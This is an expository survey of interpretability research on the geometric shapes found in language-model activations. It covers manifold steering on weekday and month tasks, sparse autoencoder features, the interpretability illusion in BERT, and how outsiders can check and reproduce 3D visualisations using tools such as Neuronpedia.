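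T-Tech's method gives a period even for an ideal walk of 150 points, which has no cycle of any kind. In the plane of the first two axes, the walk's angle around the centre of the data always changes in the same direction, by 233 degrees in total. A straight line fits the angle with an R² of 0.98, about as well as it does for Llama and Qwen, and gives a period of 184. Doubling the walk to 300 points would double the period to 368. If the first two axes held equal variance, 150 points would give a period of about 170.

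These figures are somewhat higher than 155, so the models' curves do not exactly match either example. Other waves or uneven spacing may explain the difference. GPT-2, which hardly ever breaks a line correctly, has a fitted period of 177, between those of the two examples.

T-Tech's own numbers also suggest that the angle doesn't advance at a constant rate, as a clock hand would. At an average of 1.94 degrees per character, Llama would need 186 characters for a full turn, not 155. The two estimates differ because the angle changes faster in the middle of the line than at its ends. The random walk has a similar gap, with estimates of 230 and 184.

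Testing lines of 300 characters would help show whether the fitted period of about 155 characters reflects a genuine cycle or depends on the range of counts, provided that the model can still keep track of the count. With a genuine cycle, the curve would go round almost twice, the averages for 20 and 175 characters would nearly coincide in the plane, and the fitted period would stay near 155. If the period depends on the range, it would rise to about 310. Shorter lines would not settle the question. In lines of 80 characters, even a genuine cycle of 155 would give a fitted period of about 100, because PCA would cover only part of the circle and measure the angle around the middle of that part.

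A longer period could still come from either PCA or the model stretching its curve to suit the width of the lines. To tell these apart, one could compare the average activations for the same counts in 150-character and 300-character lines, using the full vectors. If the averages hardly differ, the model has not stretched its curve, and the longer period comes from PCA.

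## Experiments on models: does the drawn shape affect behaviour?

A network can contain a shape that has no effect on its output. Suppose one layer writes cos t and sin t into two coordinates of the residual stream, and every later weight that multiplies those coordinates is zero. PCA would show a perfect circle and a probe would recover t exactly, but erasing the circle would not change any output. Real models have few weights that are exactly zero, so researchers usually intervene to test whether a shape affects the output. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, deleted the axes that hold the character count.

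Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, measured how often a readable quantity has a shape that the model uses. They studied two-digit addition and multiplication in three open models. For each quantity, such as a digit of the answer, they ran four tests at each of five layers: whether a probe can read the quantity, whether the activations form a recognisable shape, whether the shape belongs to this quantity or to a related one, and whether the output depends on the shape. Without any preprocessing, 89 per cent of the combinations of quantity and layer passed the first test. Of the 1,330 cases that reached the third test, 46 passed all four.

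The third test ruled out the most shapes. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit is 1 because 3 × 7 = 21, so activations arranged by the value of 3 × 7 will also look arranged by the last digit. Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of related quantities and counted a shape as the quantity's own only if the evidence for it then grew stronger. By this strict rule, 81 per cent of the shapes came from something else. Yet these shapes affected the output about as often as the others. An intervention can therefore show that a set of directions matters even when the researcher has mislabelled it.

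### Steering from Monday to Friday

Goodfire's weekday scene illustrates an experiment of this kind. Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters ("Starting at letter m, we increment by two") and ages ("Alice is 7 years old. Bob is 5 years older than Alice."). They recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32, reduced it to 64 dimensions with PCA, then fitted a curve through the average activation for each answer.

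They also fitted a curve to the model's outputs. For a weekday question, they treated the output as eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. The distance between two outputs p and q was

d(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²),

which is 0 if the outputs are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The average outputs for the seven days also form a ring, because when Llama answers Friday it gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday.

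To steer the model, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the last token's activation with each of 50 points on a path from one answer's average activation to another's, and recorded the outputs over 16 prompts. They compared a path along the activation curve with a straight line. In Goodfire's example, following the curve shifts the probability from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and finally Friday. Along the straight line, the probability jumps between days that are not neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation, and at some points the most likely token is not a day.

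They scored each path by how far its outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs. For the output p at each of the path's 50 points, they found the closest output q on that curve and calculated −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is 0 when p and q match perfectly. The path's score is the sum of these 50 values.

| Task | Questions | Distance correlation, curve | Distance correlation, straight line | Deviation, curve | Deviation, straight line |
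|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 84 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 48 | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 909 | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations compare distances between activations, measured along the activation curve or in a straight line, with distances along the output curve. Following the curve also reduced the deviation by a factor of about 2.8 on average. The benefit depends on the task. The weekday scores, spread over 50 points, correspond to a typical overlap Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) of 99 per cent for the curve and 98 per cent for the straight line, so for most pairs of days the teleportation must be brief or mild. For ages, the overlap is 90 per cent for the curve and 76 per cent for the straight line.

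### Distances along two curves

The order of the labels accounts for much of the 0.999 correlation, so the activation curve may not be as close to a scale model of the output curve as the correlation suggests. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the same order for both curves. The distance from age 20 to age 50 along either curve is the sum of 30 steps, and the distance from 20 to 80 is the sum of 60, so distances along both curves increase with the age gap. Even if the steps varied by a fifth of their average length, independently in the two curves, the distances between the 91 ages would still correlate at about 0.999.

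The straight-line figures are lower partly because Wurgaft and colleagues compared straight-line distances between activations with distances along the output curve, not with straight-line distances between outputs. Any curve that bends back on itself brings distant values close together, so the 0.36 for ages mainly shows that the activation curve bends a great deal. For weekdays, the comparison also includes four extra points between each pair of days, so most of its points come from the curve-fitting formula rather than from averaged activations.

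A small repetition of the weekday analysis on Gemma 2 2B, at layer 20 of 26, shows how much the order of the days contributes to the match between activations and outputs. The seven days again formed a ring in the right order in both. However, the steps from one day to the next ranged from 5 to 25 per cent of the activation ring and from 10 to 18 per cent of the output ring, and the two sets of step lengths correlate at only about 0.47. The distances around the rings between all pairs of days still correlate at about 0.83. The repetition did not steer the model, so it supports the picture but does not test whether Gemma uses the ring.

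The repetition also compared the activations with features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The features seemed to separate the days far better than the activations did, mostly because the average activations for the seven days shared a large component that gave them cosines close to 1 with each other. Subtracting the overall mean removed most of this apparent advantage, leaving neighbouring days only weakly similar and opposite days with negative cosines.

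### Curve against straight line

The steering experiment goes beyond correlation, but its design favours the curve. The activation curve passes exactly through the average activation for every answer, so the path from Monday to Friday includes the averages for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. The straight line meets only the averages for Monday and Friday. The score measures the distance to a curve through the average outputs, which gives the curved path an advantage because it visits states that the model already produces.

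The endpoints give no evidence about the shape. At layer 28, the model has only a few layers left to turn this activation into a prediction, so inserting the average for Friday should make it answer Friday whether the seven averages form a ring or a shapeless cluster.

The result for the points in between is more informative, but it does not show that the path has to be smooth. If the seven averages formed a regular ring of radius 1, straight segments joining consecutive days would never be more than 0.10 from the circle, whereas the single line from Monday to Friday would pass within 0.22 of the centre. The gap between the segments and the circle is smaller than the scatter that Gupta and colleagues measured among individual weekday activations. Wurgaft and colleagues steered along the smooth curve and the single line, but not along the segments. Their experiment therefore shows that visiting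 the days in order gives orderly outputs, but not whether curving the path between days affects those outputs.

Wurgaft and colleagues replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation on the straight line, but on the curve they replaced only the 64 PCA components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Losing that remainder could also explain some of the straight line's worse score.

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) ran the same four tasks with both paths restricted to the same 64 dimensions, and the curve's advantage almost disappeared. On weekdays, the deviation was 0.1014 for the straight line and 0.1011 for the curve (the paper's scale differs from the table's). The straight line did slightly better on months and ages, and the curve did slightly better on letters.

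This tie is hard to interpret, because neither path steered the model strongly. The intended weekday ended up with only about 5 per cent of the probability, and the intended month or age with 13 or 14 per cent. Oozeer and colleagues also used the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has extra training to follow instructions. Still, 82 per cent of the intermediate months and 95 per cent of the intermediate ages became the top answer somewhere along the curve. Running both paths with both kinds of replacement on the original model would show how much of the 2.8-fold difference comes from the shape.

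Wurgaft and colleagues' reverse test is less open to these objections. They chose a sequence of outputs along the output curve and used an optimiser to search for activations that would produce them, starting from the straight line. The search did not use the activation curve, but its paths still moved towards that curve. On a measure where 1 means that a path lies on the activation curve, the weekday paths scored 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. Months and letters gave similar results, but the paths for ages scored only 0.47, compared with 0.24 for the straight line.

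The search could adjust 32 numbers at each point, while a weekday output has only seven that can vary freely, so many other solutions probably existed. This makes the movement towards the curve more impressive. However, the 32 numbers were the leading PCA components, the directions in which the model's activations vary most, so the search could not move far from the model's usual activations.

Other experiments extended the method to surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words such as "film" and "rain" to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and gave Llama a 2,048-word text in which each word came from a square next to the previous word's square. The average activations formed a curved sheet with the layout of the grid. Moving along one direction of the sheet changed the predicted word's column and left its row almost unchanged. Word counts in the training text cannot explain this layout,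 because the grid existed only in the prompt.

They also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Distances along the activation curve and the output curve correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. This comparison is nearly circular, because the researchers calculated the "output", a list of probabilities for the car's position, from the activation's distance to each position's average activation. The predicted frames are better evidence. Following the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while following the straight line produced blurred or ambiguous cars before the car jumped to its destination.

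### The answer and the calculation

Wurgaft and colleagues chose layer 28 because they wanted the model to have finished forming the concept, so their experiments change a nearly complete answer. They acknowledge that more useful kinds of control would have to change intermediate steps. A ring of possible answers also does not show that the model found its answer by moving round the ring.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) builds on evidence that Llama 3.1 8B treats "four months after June" as 6 + 4. At layer 18, the model represents such numbers on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 that suit decimal addition, rather than on one circle of 12 months. On the circle with period 5, for example, 3 and 8 share a position. A 3D view of layer 28 shows the months arranged as a calendar, so someone looking only at that layer would probably guess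 the wrong method of calculation.

Todd and colleagues tested whether moving the model's activations closer to ideal circles would improve its answers. The model answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 36.3 per cent of all 1,074 questions, whose sums went up to 96. The researchers added a small set of weights and trained them on questions with sums up to 24. The training pulled the average layer 18 activation for each number v towards an ideal position on each circle, (cos 2πv/T, sin 2πv/T) for period T, after fitting the ideal circle's size and orientation to the model's own. It did not score the answers.

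Accuracy rose to 73.3 per cent. Ordinary training on the correct answers gave 71.9 per cent and also sharpened the circles. Comparing 3D views from before and after training would make it look as if the sharper circles caused the improvement.

But when Todd and colleagues copied only the sharpened circles into the original model, accuracy barely changed, from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent. Copying a same-sized set of random directions had as little effect. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original activations differed most. Training on the circles therefore improved accuracy mainly by changing something outside them.

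They repeated the training with the helix for character counts. Llama's average error in placing line breaks fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for ordinary training. This suggests that the published shapes are close to something the model needs. The copying experiment on months, however, gives reason not to treat the drawn part as the whole mechanism.

Replacing part of an activation can also make a shape look more important than it is, if the change reaches the output by a route the model does not normally use. Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Makelov et al. (2023) warned that such replacements can create illusions. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that this definition of an illusion would also rule out good explanations, and that the examples came from the way Makelov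 et al. trained and evaluated the method.

### Criticism of manifold steering

Deep Manifold's *Single Token Geometry 04*, a blog post from May 2026, calls the Goodfire work important but objects to its use of the word "manifold". The author asked Goodfire on X for a definition and was told that "manifolds are surfaces that locally resemble Euclidean space". The author accepts this as an introduction but finds it too weak for steering, because it does not explain what produces the surface or which movements along it make sense inside a network.

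The objection has some merit for weekdays, because seven averages do not determine a surface and the researchers choose the curve between them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, another Goodfire paper, is more cautious. It describes the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope", and leaves open whether real activations meet the mathematical definition.

Deep Manifold also criticises Wurgaft and colleagues for giving no mathematical reason why distances in the two spaces should match. They hypothesise that the structure of the concept constrains both the activations and the outputs, but they did not study where the match comes from. The post offers its author's own theory of neural networks as an alternative, but presents no new experiment to support it.

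Oozeer and colleagues make the more practical criticism that the method needs labelled averages and that someone must decide in advance whether the curve is open or closed. Nobody has such labels for a concept like flattery or refusal, a gap that Wurgaft and colleagues also list among their limitations. Oozeer and colleagues instead train a small network to find paths from the distances between outputs, without labelling the prompts. These paths deviated 12 times less than the better of the two other paths on weekdays and 2.4 times less on months, but more on letters and ages. Their method also replaces the whole activation, which they acknowledge makes the comparison uneven.

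### Curved shapes in sparse autoencoder features

If researchers don't know which shapes to look for, a sparse autoencoder might find them, since it needs no labels. But each feature is a straight direction, so a curve needs several. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes three ways of sharing the work:

- **Capture:** a few features act as coordinate axes for the whole shape. For a flat ring, two directions would be enough if their values could be negative.
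- **Shattering:** each feature covers its own small piece, so there might be one for Monday and another for Tuesday.
- **Dilution:** many features cover overlapping pieces, and no small group covers the whole.

The researchers first trained autoencoders on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. As they let more features be active at once, the result changed from shattering to capture to dilution. They then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and checked how many features it took to rebuild shapes such as the weekday ring and the curve of years. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction well past the number of dimensions each shape occupies, which is the pattern of dilution.

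Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives temperature as an example. A feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the temperature curve, and one about extreme heat is active at the other. To represent calendar years, many autoencoders learned features that respond to the last digit, so each is active once a decade. Each label may be accurate, but none mentions a temperature scale or a line of years. Turning up a single feature also pushes an activation off the curve instead of along it, which may be one reason steering with single features often works badly.

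In a 3D view that draws features as arrows, viewers cannot tell from the angles which arrows belong to the same shape. The researchers took the top three features for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and tried to group them by concept. The cosines between the arrows did not separate the groups, but a statistical model of which features tend to be active together and which exclude each other did. Applying this model to the whole autoencoder, the researchers recovered the shapes for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. They consider this kind of grouping a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the statistics less clear.

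### The same neuron in different texts

The labels in a scene can also depend on the text run through the model. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

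Neuron 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the top ten sentences for each of 25 neurons and 33 random directions, using four collections of text. Two people independently found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of those made up of random sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. A viewer would therefore have been about as likely to find a plausible label for an arrow drawn in a random direction as for one representing a neuron.

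This happens because BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from the same neighbourhood and have something in common. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so the furthest neighbourhood differs between collections. Some directions did have a consistent meaning, in that the frequency of a certain word rose or fell steadily along them, but many of these trends held in only one collection.

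BERT is far smaller than current models, and the study did not test whether its neurons affected behaviour, so its percentages may not apply to the models in today's viewers. The check is still useful, and Gupta and colleagues used a version of it when they looked for the weekday ring in web text as well as in arithmetic questions. By contrast, Kumar and colleagues used one fixed prompt for all their sums and note that their results depend on it, so the 46 cases that passed all four tests might not pass with different wording.

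## Public access: what an outsider can check and repeat

Readers need more than a picture from the publisher to test whether a shape or label persists when the prompt is reworded. A 3D view may offer any combination of four kinds of access: rotating a finished figure, opening the data behind a point, recomputing the view from released code and weights, and trying new prompts. For instance, a hosted demonstration can accept new prompts while its code and data stay private.

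### Rotating a figure and opening its data

The Precision Neurotherapeutics Lab's 3D PCA of Gemma-2-2B is a finished figure. A viewer can rotate it to check whether two clusters still look separate from other angles, but can't check whether different texts would have produced the same clusters.

Readers can sometimes find errors in a published figure by checking its numbers. *Model Neuroscience*, a Nous Research article about how models refuse harmful requests, includes a 3D "constellation" of 200 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to the caption, they lie in 15 layers and make up 0.044 per cent of the model's MLP neurons. In May 2026, Nous Research's stand-alone copy of the scene, *Refusal Circuit*, gave 21 layers and 0.087 per cent. The model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752, so 0.044 per cent is correct and 0.087 per cent is about twice the true value. Both layer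 counts can be right if the 21 includes every layer from 11 to 31 and six of those contain none of the plotted neurons.

Anyone can do this division, but the result doesn't show whether the 200 neurons matter. Nous Research plotted the neurons that differed most between contrasting prompts, and the viewer cannot see how much more these differed than the other 458,552.

One website from 2026 plots every MLP neuron in a model. Its makers pushed each of the 442,368 neurons up and then down, one at a time, asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9 per cent, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. Each neuron is a dot, coloured by the type of reply, and clicking it opens the full reply so that readers can check the colour against the text. The plot also shows how rare the non-AI replies are.

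The replies still don't establish what a neuron does in normal use. Another 35,074 replies were off topic, so pushing a neuron hard may often just disrupt the model. To test this, an outsider would have to run the model with other questions and weaker pushes.

Action Atlas, a site that plots sparse autoencoder features, provides files for running it on one's own computer. They contain finished layouts, search embeddings and written descriptions, but no raw activations or autoencoder weights. With these files alone, an outsider could reproduce every picture on the site but not check how the layouts were made.

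### Recomputing a view and trying new prompts

*CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* (2026) is a small repetition of the weekday analysis on Gemma 2 2B, which an outsider could do because the model's weights are released. Its author followed Wurgaft and colleagues' published method and shared the code as a notebook that runs in a browser.

Wurgaft and colleagues did not explain why they stopped at layer 28 of 32, so the author had to guess which layer to use. The author chose layer 20 of 26 as a rough equivalent, although layer 23 would have been closer in proportion. The ring still appeared, which suggests that it does not depend on the exact depth.

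Other outsiders have worked the same way. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* (2026) repeats a different geometric result on Llama 3.2 1B. *Jacobian Lens Playground* is a public demonstration that its developer built from Anthropic's code and from files Neuronpedia had already computed. Goodfire has released autoencoder weights for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, so readers can compute the features of any text themselves.

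New prompts can test whether a pattern extends beyond the examples the author chose, but a tool may not let users write their own. *Visualize cyclical structure in Llama model* describes a browser tool for Llama-3-8B in which the user picks a concept and GPT-4o-mini writes the prompts. Picking another concept therefore does not test whether the style of the questions creates the loop.

Neuropulse accepts any prompt after a download of about 2 GB. The prompt does not affect the layout, so trying different prompts cannot show whether the layout is meaningful.

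### Neuronpedia in late 2026

Neuronpedia, the catalogue from which AXON takes its feature labels, offers more of these levels than most 3D viewers, although its own pages are mainly text and flat charts. Johnny Lin started it in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) announced the release of the site's code and more than four terabytes of data. By late November 2026, Neuronpedia held over five terabytes and listed 43 models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That month it added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from the community, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

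Each feature has a page showing the texts that activate it most, the tokens it promotes and how often it is active. Users can also enter their own text. One reason for this, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia*, is that the top examples can mislead, as they did for BERT's neurons.

Some pages record in detail where their numbers come from. For one feature of Pythia-70M, Neuronpedia lists the dataset, the number of texts (32,768, each 128 tokens long), the number format, the layer and the point within it where the activations were read. It also names the dataset used to train the autoencoder, a different version of the same collection. But for an autoencoder that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 in 2023, Neuronpedia displays only "No Configuration Found".

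Programs can fetch all of Neuronpedia's data through a public interface. On its *API and Exports* page, Neuronpedia also offers complete downloads for some autoencoders and says it will provide others on request, usually within 48 hours. The code has an MIT licence, which lets anyone run and modify a copy. According to Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source software, a new copy starts with an empty database and no connection to a server that can run models, so the user must import the data and supply the computing power.

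Neuronpedia gives each search or steering experiment a link that users can share. The link opens a saved result without running the model again, which avoids a wait of about ten seconds and keeps the site's processors free. This is good for citation, since everyone sees the same numbers, but a reader who wants to repeat the experiment has to start a new run.

Several demonstrations run models live. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) introduced one in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. The demonstration compares Llama 3.3 70B with a version whose activations are capped along one direction to stop it from drifting out of its usual character. They invited users to try to break the capped version with their own conversations, and acknowledged that users might succeed.

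In August 2026, Neuronpedia released the software that runs its models. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes 34 standard points where the software can read or change activations, with the same names for every type of model. The shared names help outsiders repeat a result because "layer 12" is ambiguous. Some programs count layers from 0 and others from 1, and the activation could come from before the layer, after its attention heads or after its MLP.

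Lin's team compared the engine's outputs with those of other programs on more than 50 models, and published the scripts so that others can rerun the comparison. They also found several wrong outputs in the other programs, which would have looked as convincing as correct ones in a 3D view, and helped to fix them.

### How outsiders have found errors

The weekday notebook led to a correction in the same post. Emmanuel Ameisen, one of the researchers behind the character-counting study, noticed that a shared component had exaggerated the features' advantage over the raw activations. The post's author added a corrected comparison and called the remaining result "much more modest than the original framing suggested".

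This error was in a table of cosines computed without centring the data. It could not have been seen in the plots of the ring, because PCA centres the data, which removes the shared component.

In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a self-described beginner tested Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which multiplies an activation by a fitted matrix and then applies the unembedding to estimate which tokens the model is likely to output. The older logit lens leaves out the matrix. On 60 prompts, the logit lens ranked the token the model eventually output higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2. To check the code, the author replaced the fitted matrix with one that changes nothing, and the two methods gave identical results, as expected.

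At one stage, the author kept only the largest 1 per cent of the matrix's entries, and the new method then seemed to win at seven layers. But the winning predictions contained only nine different tokens, all filler such as commas, and the entries kept belonged to two of GPT-2's abnormally large coordinates. The author published this false success as a warning to others.

This repetition has limits. The author fitted the matrix on at most 150 texts, compared with about 1,000 in the original work, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. For the larger GPT-2, the author counts one win for the Jacobian lens in 23 layers, with a rank of 221 against 220 for the logit lens. A lower rank is better, so even that seems to be a loss. Readers can check such details because the code is public.

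A tool that needs no installation also reaches people who would never set up the software themselves. Goodfire's *Understanding and steering Llama 3* argues that hands-on use reveals a method's strengths and weaknesses better than papers or feature browsers do. In July 2026, Neuronpedia invited readers to try reproducing more complex results, such as planning in poetry, with a small model it had put online that translates activations into text. Neuronpedia reported that it could not reproduce them.

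Outsiders found these errors by comparing cosines, ranks and percentages, not by rotating a 3D scene. The data and code helped them more than the graphics did, though a 3D scene may still attract people who go on to check the numbers.

### How interactive views can hinder scrutiny

A visualisation can be public even when the model behind it is closed. Neuronpedia hosts graphs of how features influence each other, including some from its open Gemma-2-2B collection and some that Anthropic made from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both open in the same viewer, but readers can change the prompt and compute a new graph only for Gemma. They can't recompute the 3D views of Claude's counting curve with new prompts either, so T-Tech had to repeat the work on other models.

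The publisher may also release only part of the data. In June 2024, OpenAI announced that it had found 16 million patterns, or features, in GPT-4's activations. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a notice on its viewer in *8 posts tagged “interpretability”*. The notice said that only 65,536 features, or 0.4 per cent, were available, and that the example texts came from a public dataset instead of OpenAI's own training data. If a feature's meaning depends on the texts, as it did in BERT, the public examples could suggest a different label from the one OpenAI's researchers would choose.

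Hand-picked examples show that sensible clusters exist, but not how common they are. Goodfire, for instance, illustrates its map of Llama's features with clusters "we found interesting", and makes clear that they are not exhaustive. Readers can estimate frequency from a random sample, and Neuronpedia has a button that opens a random feature. If a reader opens 20 random features and all 20 labels fit, then probably fewer than 14 per cent of all the labels are bad, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

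Movement and depth may also persuade people without informing them, as the confidence of Poco and colleagues' participants suggests. But displays of activations can be useful. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) report in *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency* that one such display helped people judge how a chatbot's behaviour would drift.

Even complete access does not guarantee the right interpretation. Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Nick Cammarata of Goodfire on a neuron in an image classifier that researchers had long described as responding to both cats and cars. Cammarata had seen the grid of example images hundreds of times before he asked what they might all have in common and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape.

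### Why repetitions fail

Hosted demonstrations can disappear quickly. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model with one feature turned up so far that nearly every answer involved the Golden Gate Bridge. Willison noted that it was gone after about 24 hours. Readers can still find its answers but can no longer ask it new questions. In November 2026, Nous Research's article still offered its 3D constellation but carried a notice that the demonstration running Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct "is not connected".

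Scenes that need no server are likely to last longer. Ecosyste.ms' *Latent Space Explorer* describes a 3D map of concepts whose layout comes as a small static file, so the dots appear before the browser has loaded a model. Neuropulse needs no server for its calculations, but it fetches the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. If the weights file moved, new visitors could not run Neuropulse. *nn3d*, at the other extreme, draws a network's weights and activations live during training, and the view stops when the training script ends unless the user adds a line of code.

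Software changes can also prevent an outsider from repeating a study. The only computer available for the GPT-2 study was an Intel Mac, which PyTorch, the library that Anthropic's code relies on, no longer supports. The study therefore used a rewritten version of the method, with the official code for comparison. This was a stricter test than running the original, but it took more work and created new opportunities for mistakes.

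Another danger is using the wrong model. Llama 3.1 8B comes in base and Instruct versions, and the conflicting studies of weekday steering used different ones. Catalogue names can also be confusing. In late November 2026, Neuronpedia listed two entries named Gemma-4-E2B, one of which had the identifier of a different model, Gemma-4-E4B. The identifier is therefore safer to record than the name.

Compression changes the weights. A weight stored in four bits can take only 16 values. If these are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, they are about 0.13 apart, and rounding can shift a weight by almost 0.07. Neuropulse uses four-bit weights, and Neuronpedia publishes copies of some models with eight bits per weight. These small errors may hardly affect an average over many prompts, but they can noticeably change a single activation, or change whether a viewer draws a neuron that is close to its display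 threshold.

Layouts from t-SNE and UMAP depend on random numbers, but those from PCA do not. To repeat a t-SNE or UMAP layout, an outsider needs the software version and the seed, which is the number the software uses to generate those random numbers. Neuronpedia's steering page also lets users set a seed, because language models generate text partly at random.

Web pages can change or be superseded without leaving a clear record. An early draft of T-Tech's repetition of the counting study, HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), is online and dated 16 January. Its subtitle is still the advertising line from the page template, and its abstract stops just before the main finding. The finished report has a different title and affiliation, and anyone who cited the draft would have sent readers to an incomplete abstract. Archiving a dated copy of the text and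 data with a permanent identifier would avoid this.

The number of tools makes it harder to keep track of what an outsider can check and repeat. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) observe in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that interpretability tools have become easy to build but remain hard to find and organise.

### The record that a 3D view needs

An author could make a view repeatable by publishing ten items with it. The table lists what those items would be for the weekday scene, with examples of tools and studies that already publish something similar.

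| Item | Entry for the weekday scene | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Llama 3.1 8B, base version, with its number format | Neuropulse names its exact weight files |
| Prompts | All 49 questions, word for word | Neuronpedia names the dataset and the number of texts |
| Layer and token | Output of layer 28, last token | Neuronpedia gives the layer and the point within it |
| Centring | The mean vector that the software subtracts | *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* compares cosines with and without it |
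| Averaging | Whether a dot is one activation or a class mean | *Visualize cyclical structure in Llama model* explains its averages |
| Projection matrix | The three axes, each with 4,096 numbers | Action Atlas exports finished positions only |
| Seed | Unnecessary for PCA, essential for t-SNE | Neuronpedia offers one for steering |
| Explained variance | One figure for the activations and one for the means | T-Tech gives the figure for the means |
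| Control | The same analysis with shuffled labels | Storan and colleagues report shuffled results |
| Camera position | The opening view and the view in any screenshot | GLB files, a common 3D format, have a place for it |

The mean vector and the projection matrix are especially useful because a reader can run a new question through the model and use them to place its dot in the original scene. Without them, the reader has to run PCA again on all the data, which moves the axes.

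t-SNE has no such matrix, so its authors can only publish the finished positions and the settings. A viewer that accepts new points then needs another rule for placing them. Latent Space Explorer puts each new point beside its nearest neighbours and leaves the rest of the map as it was. This keeps the map stable, but the added points have not gone through the same calculation as the original ones, so the record should mark which are which.

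The full record for a small scene takes up less than a megabyte. The mean and three axes contain 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 numbers, or about 66 kilobytes at four bytes each, and all 49 original activations would need 0.8 megabytes. With those activations, a reader could recompute the PCA, the explained variance and the distances between days on an ordinary laptop, without running Llama. Gupta and colleagues' 32,799 activations from web text would need about 540 megabytes, which is too much to load with a web page but reasonable as a separate download.

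About eight numbers describe the camera's view: three for its position, three for the point it faces, one for its tilt and one for its field of view. A web page could put them in its link so that everyone who opens it starts with the same view. Latent Space Explorer lets users export and import the points they have added, but its description does not mention the viewing angle. If the angle isn't saved, two people could open the same map and see different clusters overlap.

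Exporting the shapes alone is much less useful. bampe-weights' *Can an AI visualizer help us build and audit AI models?* presents a tool that turns a model's weights into 3D files in the STL and GLB formats, which its developers suggest could help with auditing. STL files contain only the triangles that make up a surface. Someone who receives one can rotate or print the shape, but they need the rest of the record to find out which weights it represents.
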